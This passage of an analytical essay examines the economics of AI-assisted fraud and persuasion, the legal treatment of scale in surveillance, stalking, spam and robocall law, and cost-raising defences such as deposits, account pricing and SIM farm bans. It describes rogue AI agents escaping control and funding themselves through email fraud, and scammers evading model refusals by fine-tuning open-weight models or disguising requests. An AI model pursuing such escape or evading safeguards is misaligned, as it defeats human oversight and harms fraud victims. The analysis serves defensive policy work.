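Even a perfect count of scams that used AI wouldn't show how much fraud AI had caused, because AI may only be doing what people used to do by hand, as may also be true of harassment. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing similar scams with and without it, or similar groups of people who faced different amounts of it, and national totals don't allow either comparison.

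### What a self-supporting AI could earn from fraud

The size of the market also matters for a different threat: AI agents that escape human control and have to pay for their own computers. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It suggested that such agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send them money.

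The FBI's figures for 2025 give a slightly lower number. Victims reported losing $3.05 billion to this fraud in 24,768 complaints, so 5% would be about $152 million from some 1,240 victims. The total would reach several hundred million dollars only if it included unreported losses or victims in other countries. The agents would also lose some of the money to laundering costs and bank reversals.

The 5% share is an assumption, and the cost of conversation wouldn't limit it. At the peak-hour price calculated earlier, $152 million would pay for about 20 billion ten-turn conversations with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, more than two for every person alive. The agents would run out of companies to deceive long before they spent that much on conversation.

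Rogue agents might win more than 5% because they could keep going at returns too low for a human criminal to live on. Herley and Florêncio similarly expected phishers with low costs to drive out those with higher costs. But the agents would also compete with each other and with criminals who use the same cheap models. Once takings were near the ceiling, doubling the number of agents would double their computing bill but increase their income by much less.

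## How the law treats scale as a change in the act

Much of what a persuasive agent can do is lawful when one person does it once. Anyone may write to a stranger, argue for a candidate or object to a proposed regulation. If an agent does the same thing a million times, judges and legislators have to decide whether that is a million lawful acts or something different. They have faced versions of this problem before, in disputes over police surveillance, stalking, bulk email and automated phone calls. (Fraud is illegal from the first victim, so the problem matters more for harassment, flooding and persuasion that isn't fraudulent.)

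### When following someone took a team of officers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a warrant for a search. Following a car on a public road doesn't count as a search, so police could follow anyone there without a warrant. They seldom did so for long because it took too many officers.

In *United States of America v. Bernardo Garcia*, police in rural Wisconsin had hidden a GPS tracker, which cost a couple of hundred dollars, under the bumper of a car that a suspected methamphetamine maker was driving. The federal judge Richard Posner (2007) decided that this wasn't a search, because the tracker replaced following the car, which wasn't a search either. But he added that the new devices "enable, as the old (because of expense) do not, wholesale surveillance". If police started tracking thousands of cars at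 random, he wrote, it would be premature to dismiss this as merely an efficient alternative to hiring another ten million officers. He left open whether such tracking would be a search, because these police had tracked only people they already suspected.

Five years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *US v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that officers had carried out a search when they tracked a suspected drug trafficker's Jeep by GPS for 28 days. Justice Scalia's majority opinion relied on the officers' having physically attached the device to the Jeep. Justice Alito, writing for four justices, relied instead on the length of the tracking. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, which only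 an unusually important case could have justified. Justice Sotomayor added that because GPS tracking is cheap and secret, it escapes the ordinary checks of limited police resources and community hostility.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (McCubbin, *Summary*, 2018), the Court required police to get a warrant before obtaining location records from a phone company. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, repeated Alito's point about cost and noted that phone records let police follow a person's past movements without having chosen a suspect beforehand.

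### Ten times cheaper

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, calculated how much cheaper the new methods were than the old ones, a comparison that appears in none of these opinions. They proposed a rule that if a new technique costs a tenth or less of what surveillance costs without it, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and the Fourth Amendment applies. Soltani, in *The Cost of Surveillance*, traces the idea to a hearing at which a congressman asked how GPS tracking differed from following someone down the street.

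They estimated that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour, including benefits. Secretly following a car through a city takes five agents in five cars, so the team can follow whichever way the driver turns. A "beeper", a radio transmitter that police used in the 1980s, cuts this to two agents in one car. A GPS tracker needs only four hours of agents' time to fit and remove, plus a $40 monthly fee. The estimates leave out equipment and the time spent studying the results.

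| Method | Cost per hour, one day | Cost per hour, 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car and a beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from a phone company | $1.25–5.21 | $0.04–4.17 | $30–2,800 |

The rule fits the Supreme Court's decisions up to that point. In 1983 the Court allowed police to follow a car on public roads with a beeper, a device that made tracking about 2.6 times cheaper. Over four weeks, GPS tracking was nearly 300 times cheaper than beeper tracking. After *Jones*, the FBI had to get warrants for about 3,000 trackers or turn them off. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following 3,000 people would take 15,000 agents at any one time, more than the 13,785 the FBI had in total. Because FBI agents average 50 hours a week, round-the-clock coverage would take about 50,000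 agents.

The same figures can also give the time limit that Alito declined to name. Fitting a tracker costs $240 whether police use it for an hour or a month, so for the first hour GPS is hardly cheaper than tailing a suspect with five cars. It becomes ten times cheaper than the cars after about nine hours, and ten times cheaper than a beeper after about 21.

Bankston and Soltani admit that their tenfold threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", but defend it as easy to apply because a judge can check costs more easily than what people expect. A less obvious weakness is that they compare a technique with the previous generation of technology, so two successive fivefold reductions would never trigger the rule, even though together they make a 25-fold reduction.

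### Two hours of a suspect's movements

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the latest decision in this line, partly supports and partly undercuts a cost-based rule. Police had no suspect in the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to provide data on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 people. The police narrowed these to nine, received two hours of movements for each, and then asked for three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

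Six justices agreed that the police had carried out a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, repeated the point made in *Jones* and *Carpenter* that older surveillance was difficult and costly. Police could now reconstruct the movements of any number of people with almost no effort.

Kagan rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count, replying that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on whether an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. A time limit would also be easy to get round. If the limit were six hours, she asked, could an officer request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Scalia had made a similar objection to Alito in 2012, asking why four weeks was "surely" too long and what the answer would be for two days.

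Alito dissented in *Chatrie*, partly because two hours was so short, so his passage on cost has had more influence than he seems to have wanted. The majority treats cheapness as part of the reason location records need protection at all, but doesn't require judges to measure it in each case. The protection applies even to a small use of a tool that lets police follow everyone.

The tenfold rule would have given odd results for two hours of tracking. Five cars would cost $550. At the phone companies' 2009 prices, the smallest possible bill was $30 from Sprint, $100 from T-Mobile and $125 from AT&T. Getting the data would be a search if the suspect used Sprint, but not if he used either of the others. (Bankston and Soltani thought that phone tracking would always meet their test, but they spread each bill over at least a full day.)

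The decision may not help Chatrie. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), courts will almost certainly let prosecutors use the evidence because the police relied on a warrant in good faith. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Google now stores location data on people's phones and says it can no longer answer geofence requests, but many other apps still collect such data.

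### Messages that are lawful one at a time

Stalking law deals with repetition directly. US federal law requires a "course of conduct", which can be as few as two acts if they show a continuing purpose. Sending a gift, waiting outside an office and posting a photograph of a house may each be lawful, but together they can be a crime if the purpose was to harass one person and the acts would reasonably be expected to cause that person substantial distress.

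This law covers a stalker who has an agent write 1,000 messages, but it would also cover one who wrote two by hand. The number of messages is evidence of intent and distress, but the cost of sending them is irrelevant. The law is less useful when nobody intended the harassment. If the owner of the agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer is telling the truth, it would be hard to prove that he meant to harass anyone. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening Facebook messages, the Supreme Court held that recklessness is enough to punish a threat. A prosecutor might argue that leaving an agent unsupervised is reckless, though the agent's post was an insult rather than a threat.

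Stalking law also counts acts against a particular victim, so an agent that has one unwelcome conversation with each of a million people hasn't stalked any of them.

Companies that received bulk email also sued for trespass to chattels, an old legal claim covering interference with someone's movable property. Cyber Promotions sent large amounts of advertising to customers of CompuServe, an early internet provider, and continued after CompuServe told it to stop. According to Open Casebook's *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (2016), CompuServe claimed that the volume burdened its mail-processing computers and damaged its reputation with customers. Judge Graham (1997), in *CompuServe Incorporated vs. Cyber Promotions, Inc*, granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops the conduct while the case continues. Although no single advertisement would have slowed CompuServe's computers,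 he accepted that using up their storage and processing power reduced their value, even without physical damage.

Six years later, Intel lost a similar case against a former employee, Kourosh Hamidi. He had sent as many as 35,000 employees six emails criticising how the company treated its staff, and Intel wanted him to stop. In *Intel v. Hamidi*, the California Supreme Court ruled that email isn't a trespass if it "neither damages the recipient computer system nor impairs its functioning". The vote was 4–3, and the emails hadn't slowed Intel's system, according to Internet Library's *Intel Corp. v. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi*. One dissenting judge compared Hamidi to an intruder who takes over a company's mail cart and drops unwanted leaflets on 30,000 desks, as the law firm Littler recounts.

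The two decisions are compatible because CompuServe had evidence of a burden on its computers and Intel didn't. Intel's real complaint was about the time its employees spent reading and discussing the emails. If every employee had spent one minute on each email, the total would have been 3,500 hours. The majority didn't count this lost time as harm to the computers.

A persuasive agent mostly causes the kind of harm Intel complained about, which is the loss of people's time. Ten turns of text take up less space than one photograph, so an agent can occupy thousands of people for hours without noticeably slowing a mail server. A volunteer project that receives false bug reports would have the same difficulty, since the reports take up its experts' evenings without disrupting its servers. Trespass law would probably help only against an agent that sent enough traffic to strain the equipment.

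### Counting emails and pricing calls

Legislators can avoid disputes over when many acts become a different act by writing a number into the law. 18 U.S.C. 1037, part of the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, makes it a crime to send "multiple" commercial emails with forged sender information, and defines "multiple" as more than 100 in 24 hours, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year. The maximum sentence for a first offence is normally one year, but it rises to three for someone who sends more than 2,500 in 24 hours, 25,000 in 30 days or 250,000 in a year.

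These limits suited ordinary spam. The Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign would have passed the daily limit in under a second. At Storm's rate of sales per email, a spammer who stayed within the yearly limit would have waited more than a thousand years for a sale. Personalised messages can be worth sending in much smaller numbers. If one recipient in ten clicked, and each click were worth the $3.20 that Heiding and colleagues' middle assumptions imply, 10,000 emails would bring in $3,200. A sender could stay within every limit by sending 27 a day. Stealing the money would still be fraud, but a dishonest marketer who stopped short of fraud could escape this law.

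The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) has no such minimum, so liability starts with the first call. It bans most artificial or prerecorded voice calls to mobile phones unless the person called has agreed to them, and it also limits which of these calls can be made to home phones. The recipient can sue for $500 for each illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A million illegal calls could therefore lead to claims of $500 million.

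In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the TCPA, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial". A company therefore can't avoid the ban by arguing that its agent holds a real conversation instead of playing a recording.

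The damages are large compared with the price of a call. A five-minute call with OpenAI's GPT-Live costs about 25 cents, so if one call in 2,000 led to a payment of $500 in damages, the expected cost of calling would double. That should matter to a business with an address and a bank account, but a scammer whom nobody can identify pays no damages.

The ruling also doesn't cover agents that chat by text, because it concerns voices. It doesn't help people who phone the scammer themselves after seeing an advertisement, either. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges in civil cases don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA. A judge could therefore decide that an AI voice isn't an "artificial voice" under the TCPA, although the term seems a natural description of one.

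### Whom a limit on scale would catch

Making something cheap doesn't make it harmful. Posner pointed out that the Fourth Amendment can't sensibly require police to be no more efficient in the twenty-first century than in the eighteenth. Simmons builds on this in *Ending the Zero-Sum Game*, treating criminal justice as an industry that uses up money and privacy to produce crime control. A technique that catches more criminals with little money and little intrusion on privacy is highly productive, so the law should remove restrictions on it. On this view, the law should demand more justification from the police when a technique intrudes more on privacy, not simply because it has become cheaper.

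Bankston and Soltani reply that they object to sudden, radical increases in police power without new legal limits, but welcome ordinary improvements in efficiency. This answers part of the objection. If a technique becomes a hundred times cheaper, police will probably use it on many more people, so the total loss of privacy can rise even if each use is no more intrusive. But the ratio of costs doesn't show how much more police will use it, or whether the extra surveillance is worthwhile.

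The objection is stronger for conversation. A rule triggered by the low cost of conversation would also restrict a clinic that used the same cheap agent to persuade patients to take their medicine, or a charity that used one to ask for donations. For scams, Simmons's reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion, because the industry produces theft, and making it more productive only adds to the harm.

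Limits on bulk messages can also restrict political speech. Virginia made it a crime to send unsolicited bulk email with false routing information, and a felony to send more than 10,000 such emails in a day. Jeremy Jaynes did this on three days in July 2003 and received a nine-year sentence. In *Jaynes v. Commonwealth* (2008), Virginia's Supreme Court overturned his convictions because the law applied to all bulk email, including political and religious messages. False routing information is one way to send email anonymously, and the First Amendment protects anonymous political speech. Jaynes sent advertisements, but he could still challenge the law because it restricted other people's protected speech.

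The court objected to Virginia forbidding anonymity to people who weren't selling anything, and didn't decide that counting messages was unconstitutional. The federal law avoids this problem by covering only commercial email. The TCPA shows that a broader restriction can also survive. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political groups challenged the ban on automated calls to mobile phones. The Supreme Court struck out an exception for collecting government debts and left the ban in place, including for political calls. Legislators can therefore place some restrictions on how people deliver a message, provided that they don't favour particular subjects. A law limiting how many voters someone may argue with would be much harder to defend.

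### Whether AI conversation passes the tenfold test

Bankston and Soltani proposed their rule only for location tracking, but their calculation is easy to repeat with the costs of human and AI conversation given earlier. The last two columns show how much cheaper or more expensive the AI is than the person.

| Work done by a person | Cost of the person | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 |
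|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes at the US federal minimum wage | 60¢ | 81 times cheaper | 2.7 times cheaper |
| Five minutes at $2 an hour | 17¢ | 22 times cheaper | 1.3 times more expensive |
| Thirty-day relationship, worker costing $1,500 a month | $37.50 | 14 times cheaper | 2 times more expensive |
| Thirty-day relationship, worker costing $300 a month | $7.50 | 2.7 times cheaper | 10 times more expensive |

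GPS was more than ten times cheaper than a beeper even at its highest hourly rate in the first table. Conversation passes only if the model is cheap and the person it replaces costs enough. The rule works especially poorly for the last row. A gang that spends almost nothing on its forced labourers has the least to save by replacing them, so its switch to agents wouldn't count as a change under the rule.

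The result also depends on the price of accounts, because Bankston and Soltani include fees that rise with use. A WhatsApp account that lasts for 20 conversations adds about five cents to each. With that included, someone on the US minimum wage costs about 11 times as much as DeepSeek's model, and someone who earns $2 an hour costs less than four times as much. More expensive accounts would reduce these ratios further.

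Nobody could have hired enough officers to follow every car in the country, but human workers already carried out mass persuasion in call centres, political campaigns and scam compounds. Ten million five-minute conversations would take about 400 people working full-time for a year, which a government or a large company could afford. Agents make this activity cheaper for such organisations and newly possible for one person with $75,000, which is what the conversations would cost with DeepSeek's model, but a single cost ratio doesn't show that difference.

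### The police and private speakers

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a scammer or an advertiser can't violate it, however many people their agents talk to. In disputes over persuasion, the Constitution more often protects the speaker, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. A judge therefore couldn't use the tenfold rule to order a private campaign to switch off its agents.

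The idea behind the rule can also apply when someone other than the government does the harm. Bankston and Soltani took it from the law professor Harry Surden, who argued that physical and technological obstacles work like regulations by making some conduct so difficult or expensive that nobody needs to forbid it. When technology removes an obstacle, policymakers can replace it with a legal one. People with modest savings never had a legal right to be safe from patient, attentive scammers, and for a long time they didn't need one because the labour cost too much. Alito also thought legislators were better placed than judges to deal with rapid changes in technology.

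Sotomayor's point about secrecy also applies to agents, at least those that pose as people. Neighbours might complain if a campaign sent paid strangers to befriend everyone on their street, but they can't object to a hundred fake members of a local Facebook group if they believe the members are real. A requirement to disclose that a speaker is an AI would make some of those objections possible again without limiting how much anyone can say, although scammers would ignore it.

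Judges have also considered scale in disputes between private parties. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), authors sued Meta for training its AI models on their books without permission. Two days before the ruling, another judge had compared such training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, in a similar case against Anthropic. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison, arguing that teaching children to write is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. On this view, copying books to train a model can be unlawful because of how much the model can produce, even if none of its outputs copies anyone's work.

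But Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not offered enough evidence that AI-written books were hurting sales of their own. Intel had lost for a similar reason, because it showed many emails but no damage to its computers. Someone who sued over a flood of AI conversations would also need to show damage, and lost time and attention might not be enough under trespass law.

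## Defences that make reaching people and holding accounts cost more

An attacker with a persuasive agent still has to get a message in front of someone, usually from an account that another company can close. Email providers, phone companies and platforms can make those steps more expensive without waiting for a judge to decide whether lost time counts as damage. Let *s* be a charge for each contact, *A* the price of an account, *L* the number of contacts it makes before the platform bans it, *g* the share of contacts that get past filters, *r* the share of those that get a reply, and *c* the cost of the AI conversation. Then

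cost per conversation = *c* + (*s* + *A* / *L*) / (*g* × *r*)

Suppose an account costs $1 and lasts for 100 contacts, half of those contacts get past the filters, and one in 20 of those that do gets a reply. Each conversation then costs 40 cents in accounts and, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.75 cents in tokens. A free model would save the attacker less than 2%, while a charge of one cent per contact would nearly double the cost of each conversation.

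### A small computation for every email

The best-known proposal for such a charge comes from *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992), which suggested that the sender's computer should solve a puzzle for each email. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so nobody can reuse an answer, and solving many puzzles together saves no work. Checking an answer must be much quicker than finding it, for example a hundredth of a second compared with ten seconds.

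One of their puzzles is to find a square root modulo a large prime *p*, meaning a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. The recipient's computer can check the answer with one multiplication, but finding it takes at least about log *p* multiplications by any known method, or roughly 1,000 for a prime of 1,024 bits.

If each email required ten seconds of computation, one computer would take 116 days to send a million. Dwork and Naor exempted friends, whom each user could list, and let honest bulk mailers pay a fee to an agent who knew a shortcut for the computation.

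Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day, including electricity and an internet connection. At roughly the market rate of 0.005 cents per email, the computer had to send 20,000 emails a day to pay for itself, so a puzzle that took 4.3 seconds would remove the profit. But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents, and many advertisers could afford that again. Stopping them would take a puzzle of about 43 seconds, which limits each computer to 2,000 emails a day. Spammers could also use hijacked computers to solve the puzzles. If they had a million of these, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would take a puzzle of nearly six minutes, which limits each computer to 250 emails a day.

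Laurie and Clayton checked both limits against the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. After an allowance for slower machines, the limits would have stopped 0.6% of honest customers in one case and 1.6% in the other, even though the average computer sent only about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists. Measured hour by hour, the puzzles would have inconvenienced more of them, 5% or 13%, because many people switched on their computers only when they had email to send.

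The table repeats the calculation for attacks that earn more per contact. It shows how long a puzzle would have to take to cancel the earnings, still at a cost of $1 per computer per day. The phishing row assumes one click per 100 emails, worth $3.20 under Heiding and colleagues' middle assumptions. The last row assumes that a gang writes to 50,000 people, about the number in one worker's records for a month, and that one of them makes a typical romance-scam transfer of $4,600.

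| Attack | Earnings per contact | Puzzle needed | Emails one computer could send in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm's pharmacy spam | 0.0004¢ | 0.3 seconds | 256,000 |
| Spam at the 2004 market rate | 0.005¢ | 4.3 seconds | 20,000 |
| Personalised phishing | 3.2¢ | 46 minutes | 31 |
| Romance scam | 9.2¢ | 2.2 hours | 11 |

A computer that sends 60 emails a day can spend at most 24 minutes on each, and that much computer time costs 1.7 cents. Requiring a puzzle for every email therefore can't stop an attack that earns more than 1.7 cents per contact without also stopping the average user. Laurie and Clayton pointed out that special-purpose hardware would solve puzzles more cheaply than ordinary computers, so the real limit is below 1.7 cents. Hijacked computers are an even bigger problem for this defence because a conversational scam needs so few contacts. With the six-minute puzzle, seven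 hijacked computers could reach all 50,000 people in a month.

### Charging only strangers, and giving the money back

Most honest email goes to people who already know the sender, so proof of work could be required only for introductions. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the result, but expected many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring senders to solve a puzzle only when a filter already suspects their email. That would work better against pharmacy spam than against an agent whose first message is just a greeting, because a filter has less reason to suspect a greeting.

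Email providers eventually controlled most spam with filters and records of each sender's reputation. According to the cryptocurrency site Nakamoto, this removed the need for Hashcash, a puzzle system from 1997.

Charging money avoids the problem of slow computers. A ten-cent stamp on every message to a stranger would cancel the 9.2 cents in the table. Someone who writes to two strangers a day would pay $73 a year, and a charity or small business would pay far more. With a refundable deposit, the recipient keeps the ten cents only if the message was unwelcome. If recipients kept 2% of honest people's deposits, the person writing to two strangers a day would lose about $1.50 a year.

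However, persuasive agents are good at getting deposits back. The romance gang loses money on a ten-cent deposit only if recipients keep more than 92% of them. If half of the recipients enjoyed the first few messages and returned the money, the deposit would have to exceed 18 cents for the gang to lose money. Holding deposits for several months would help, though honest senders would then have more money tied up. Dishonest recipients could also advertise a job that doesn't exist and keep the applicants' deposits.

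Deposits should work better against harassment and flooding, where the messages are obviously unwelcome. The stalker who could send 1,000 messages for $5 could afford fewer than 50 if each required a ten-cent deposit, which the victim could keep. When the curl project paid about $1,000 for a real security flaw, a report that cost one cent was worth sending if it had a one in 100,000 chance of success. A $10 deposit, lost if the report was wrong, would have raised that to about one in 100, but beginners who made honest mistakes would have lost their $10 too.

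### What a fake account costs

Platforms already make opening an account cost more by asking for a phone number. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks what vendors charge to get around this check. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found average worldwide prices of 8 cents for Meta, Grindr and Shopify, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 12 cents for Amazon and 89 cents for Telegram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts display a phone number, so an operation aimed at one country needs numbers from that country. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The team found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where operations can use accounts registered in any country.

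COTSI's *Methodology* bases the averages on vendors' advertised prices, giving more weight to vendors with more stock. But the verifications they advertise don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which are cheap to buy in bulk but are recognised and blocked by many platforms. If a vendor charges ten cents per number and gives no refunds, a verified account costs 48 cents at the lower success rate and 11 cents at the higher one.

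Banks and currency exchanges usually also ask for proof of identity. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete synthetic identities able to pass these checks sell for as little as $200.

The next table shows these prices divided by the number of contacts an account makes before the platform bans it. It assumes that every message gets through and that one person in 20 replies.

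| Account | Banned after 10 contacts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Instagram, $0.10 | 20¢ per conversation | 2¢ | 0.2¢ |
| WhatsApp, $1.02 | $2.04 | 20¢ | 2¢ |
| Average platform in Japan, $4.93 | $9.86 | 99¢ | 10¢ |
| Synthetic identity, $200 | $400 | $40 | $4 |

For a $70 theft that uses WhatsApp and DeepSeek's model to break even, one in every 2,500 people who reply has to pay if each account lasts for 1,000 contacts. If each account lasts for only ten contacts, one in 34 has to pay. Banning accounts ten times sooner raises the scammer's costs as much as making accounts ten times more expensive, and a platform can do it without the help of phone companies or legislators.

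Banning accounts quickly also harms honest users. If one in 50 people contacted by a scammer reports the account, and the platform bans it after two reports, the scammer can reach about 100 people before losing it. Banning after a single report would halve that number, but would let anyone with a grudge get someone else's account closed.

Scammers can adapt by making each account last longer. They can hijack an old account with real friends, or place an advertisement and let targets write first, as the fake dating service in Indonesia did. They can also move people to another app after the first reply, so that later complaints reach a different company. Agents make it cheaper to keep an account looking normal between scams. At the price calculated earlier for an AI swarm member, 50 ordinary posts a day cost about nine cents.

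### Bans and raids on SIM farms

The vendors depend on SIM farms, devices that hold many SIM cards at once. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence in the UK to possess or supply one without a good reason. The ban covers devices that can use five or more cards, and the fine in England and Wales has no upper limit. *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) quotes the fraud minister as saying in November that the ban was in force.

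The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* (2025), an assessment of the ban, found a 16-card device on sale for £1,135.20. Suppose each card can verify accounts on 200 platforms, and the device is used with ten sets of cards. Spread over those 32,000 verifications, the device adds about 3.5p to the cost of each. If the ban doubled the device's price, each verification would cost another 3.5p. That would be a large rise on the UK's average of ten US cents, but would hardly matter to someone running a $70 scam with long-lived accounts.

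Vendors can also get around a national ban by selling numbers from other countries. After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications in September 2025, but those based in Russia kept selling foreign numbers. The Home Office assessment defines a SIM farm by its physical cards, which leaves out virtual numbers, though ministers can extend the SIM farm ban to other technology. Some honest businesses that use many cards to get a better data connection must now be able to justify it.

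Raids can remove many accounts at once. In October 2025, police in Latvia and elsewhere seized 1,200 SIM boxes, 40,000 active cards and two websites that rented out numbers from more than 80 countries, according to Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* links the network to over 49 million accounts. If a replacement card costs $5, replacing all 40,000 would cost $200,000, or about 0.4 cents for each account the network had supplied. Police also arrested seven people, which was probably a bigger deterrent than the loss of equipment.

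A UK operation reported in November 2026 led to eight arrests and recovered more than a million stolen card details, after the phone company VodafoneThree identified suspicious activity and alerted the police (Baldock, 2026, *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*).

It will be hard to tell how much fraud the ban prevents. The Home Office can count blocked texts and seized devices, but it doesn't know how many scams there were to begin with, and other measures are starting at the same time. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Crime and policing bill opinion* (2025) rated the plans for monitoring and evaluation "very weak". The Cambridge team suggests tracking prices with COTSI. If the price of a UK verification rises while prices in similar countries stay the same, the ban has probably made accounts scarcer.

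### Phone numbers that callers have to own

*New rules to thwart text message scammers and protect consumers and businesses* (2026), from the UK telecoms regulator Ofcom, are meant to make each phone number less useful to scammers. They require mobile providers to limit how many texts a pay-as-you-go SIM can send, which lowers *L*, and to block scammers' numbers and any texts containing known malicious links, which lowers *g*. Providers were already blocking an estimated 600 million scam texts a year, yet 40% of UK mobile users had received a suspicious message in the previous three months.

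A "wrong number" text contains no link for a mobile provider to block. Volume limits do affect it, but a scammer can send the same opening message through a messaging app, which the provider doesn't control.

Ofcom can also fine companies that supply numbers carelessly. It fined the provider Tismi £437,500 for failing to stop scammers from misusing its UK numbers (Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom fines Tismi £437,500 for failure to prevent misuse*). Such fines give providers a reason to check their customers, and honest customers will pay for some of that checking.

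Caller authentication deals with *spoofing*, in which a caller makes a false number appear on the recipient's screen. Ofcom now expects phone companies to withhold the number when a call from abroad appears to come from a UK mobile, unless they can verify it. US phone companies attach digital signatures to calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, so the receiving company can check them. A valid signature authenticates the number but not the caller's honesty. A scammer can still pass the check by renting a real number, but must pay for it and replace it when people report it. Withholding numbers also affects some travellers, whose calls home may go unanswered because the number is hidden.

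### Proof that an account belongs to a person

If phone numbers are too cheap, platforms could ask for something people can't buy in bulk. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes digital certificates that show the holder is a person without revealing who they are. It argues that the need for them is growing because AI accounts are becoming cheaper to run and harder to tell from people's.

If an organisation gives each person only one credential, and a platform allows one account per credential, a banned scammer has to find another person willing to lend a credential, rather than just buy another phone number. If people rent out their credentials for $20, each account lasts for 100 contacts, and one contact in 20 replies, the scammer pays $4 per conversation, about 20 times the cost with a WhatsApp account.

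How well this works would depend on the price of renting a credential, which could be low. Money mules already let criminals use their bank accounts. Scam compounds hold thousands of people, and the owners could take their credentials. Traffickers would then have a new use for workers whose conversations an agent can now handle. A credential also can't show who is typing, so its owner could let an agent use the account all day.

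Honest users would give up some anonymity, or at least have to trust the issuer to protect it, and people without identity documents might not be able to get a credential. The UK government faces a similar trade-off with phones. It planned a call for evidence in 2026 on reducing anonymity in communications, according to ISPA, the trade association for internet providers.

### When some models refuse

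Model providers can train their models to refuse, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts. All of these can raise *c*, but an attacker can choose from many models:

*c* = the lowest total of (price + cost of getting round the safeguards) among capable models

If one model refuses every time, as Grok did in Squire's marketplace study, the scammer switches to another. The cheapest model in that study also collected the most payments, so stricter safeguards on the others would not have raised the scammer's costs. If that model had also refused, the next cheapest would have cost 0.3 cents per payment instead of 0.1.

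Open-weight models set a ceiling on *c*. Someone who runs DeepSeek's model on rented machines has no account with the developer to lose, and the developer can't read the conversations. Further training can remove a model's refusals, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. If a small gang runs the model so inefficiently that it pays ten times DeepSeek's peak-hour price, a ten-turn conversation costs 7.5 cents, which is still less than the 20 cents for a WhatsApp account that lasts for 100 contacts. The ceiling falls whenever somebody releases a cheaper model that is good enough.

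Attackers can also get round bans on paid accounts cheaply if they can open new ones. COTSI lists OpenAI among the services for which vendors sell phone verifications, and puts the typical price of a verification across all services at around 50 cents.

Safeguards matter more if the best closed models are much more persuasive than the open ones, particularly in romance scams, where a single extra transfer can cover the price of a better model. Monitoring also helps providers learn how scammers operate. OpenAI learned how the network near Poipet recruited its "chatters" because the network used ChatGPT. However, scammers can disguise much of their work as requests to translate or polish a message, and a provider that refused all such requests would turn away many honest customers.

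Better training of the popular models could prevent much of the harm that nobody intends, even while worse models remain available. For example, the owner of an agent that might bully a volunteer isn't looking for a model willing to do it.

### Filters that read for the recipient

A filter that blocks 95% of scam messages makes the attacker send 20 times as many to reach the same number of people. If a WhatsApp account lasts 100 contacts, the filter raises the cost per conversation from 20 cents to $4.08. If contacts are free, the filter only makes the attacker use up the list of targets faster. Filters and expensive accounts therefore work much better together than separately.

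Laurie and Clayton cite tests from 2003 in which the best commercial email filters already cut spam to 6% of the volume of legitimate email. They estimate that each person was sent 80 spam and 45 legitimate emails per day, which implies that the filters blocked about 97% of spam. But those filters were sorting millions of similar messages, and an agent can write each one differently.

Call screening has become somewhat less effective. A phone that asks callers to state their name and purpose used to stop recorded messages, which couldn't answer, but a voice agent can. At five cents a minute, a 20-second explanation costs the caller under two cents.

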